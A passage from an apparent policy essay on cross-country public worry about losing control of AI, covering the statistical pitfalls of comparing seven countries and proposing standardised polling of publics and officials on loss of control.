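The rows for wealth, Marxism and authoritarian rule are almost identical, so comparing these countries can hardly separate the three explanations. South Korea contradicts all three, and it is hard to dismiss as an exception when there are only seven countries.

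### Seven countries are fewer than they look

With so few cases, some explanations will fit by luck. Suppose three of the seven countries are worried, and a trait that has no influence on worry also occurs in three of the seven. There are 35 ways to choose three countries from seven, so there is about a 3% chance that the trait occurs in exactly the three worried countries. With nine unrelated traits of this kind, the chance that at least one would match is about 23%.

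The seven countries are not fully independent cases either. In 1889 the scientist Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across societies because some might have copied others. Views about AI can also spread between countries. The British follow American arguments in English, South Koreans and Japanese watch each other's television, and officials from all seven countries were at Bletchley.

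More polls like the existing ones would not help much, because hardly any ask about loss of control. Dreksler and colleagues want governments and research institutions to pay for standardised surveys that track opinion over time. For this subject, the most useful addition would be a question on loss of control, worded the same way in every country and every year.

Pollsters could ask how likely it is that, within twenty years, people will be unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system, and separately how bad that would be. They should describe the system plainly, because confidence in AI falls when people hear "superintelligence", according to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*. They should also ask about an unrelated danger, such as a pandemic, to adjust for differences in how people in each country tend to answer survey questions.

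Officials should answer the same questions anonymously. A hundred civil servants and legislators in each country would be enough to show whether British and French officials differ in how likely they think loss of control is, or only in what their leaders say at summits. The survey should also include countries with unusual combinations of traits. Norway, Switzerland and Israel are rich democracies where people are fairly positive about AI, while South Africa is much poorer and has one of the highest scores on Morning Consult's measure of fear. Taiwan should be included despite its complications, because no other democracy has so much in common with mainland China.
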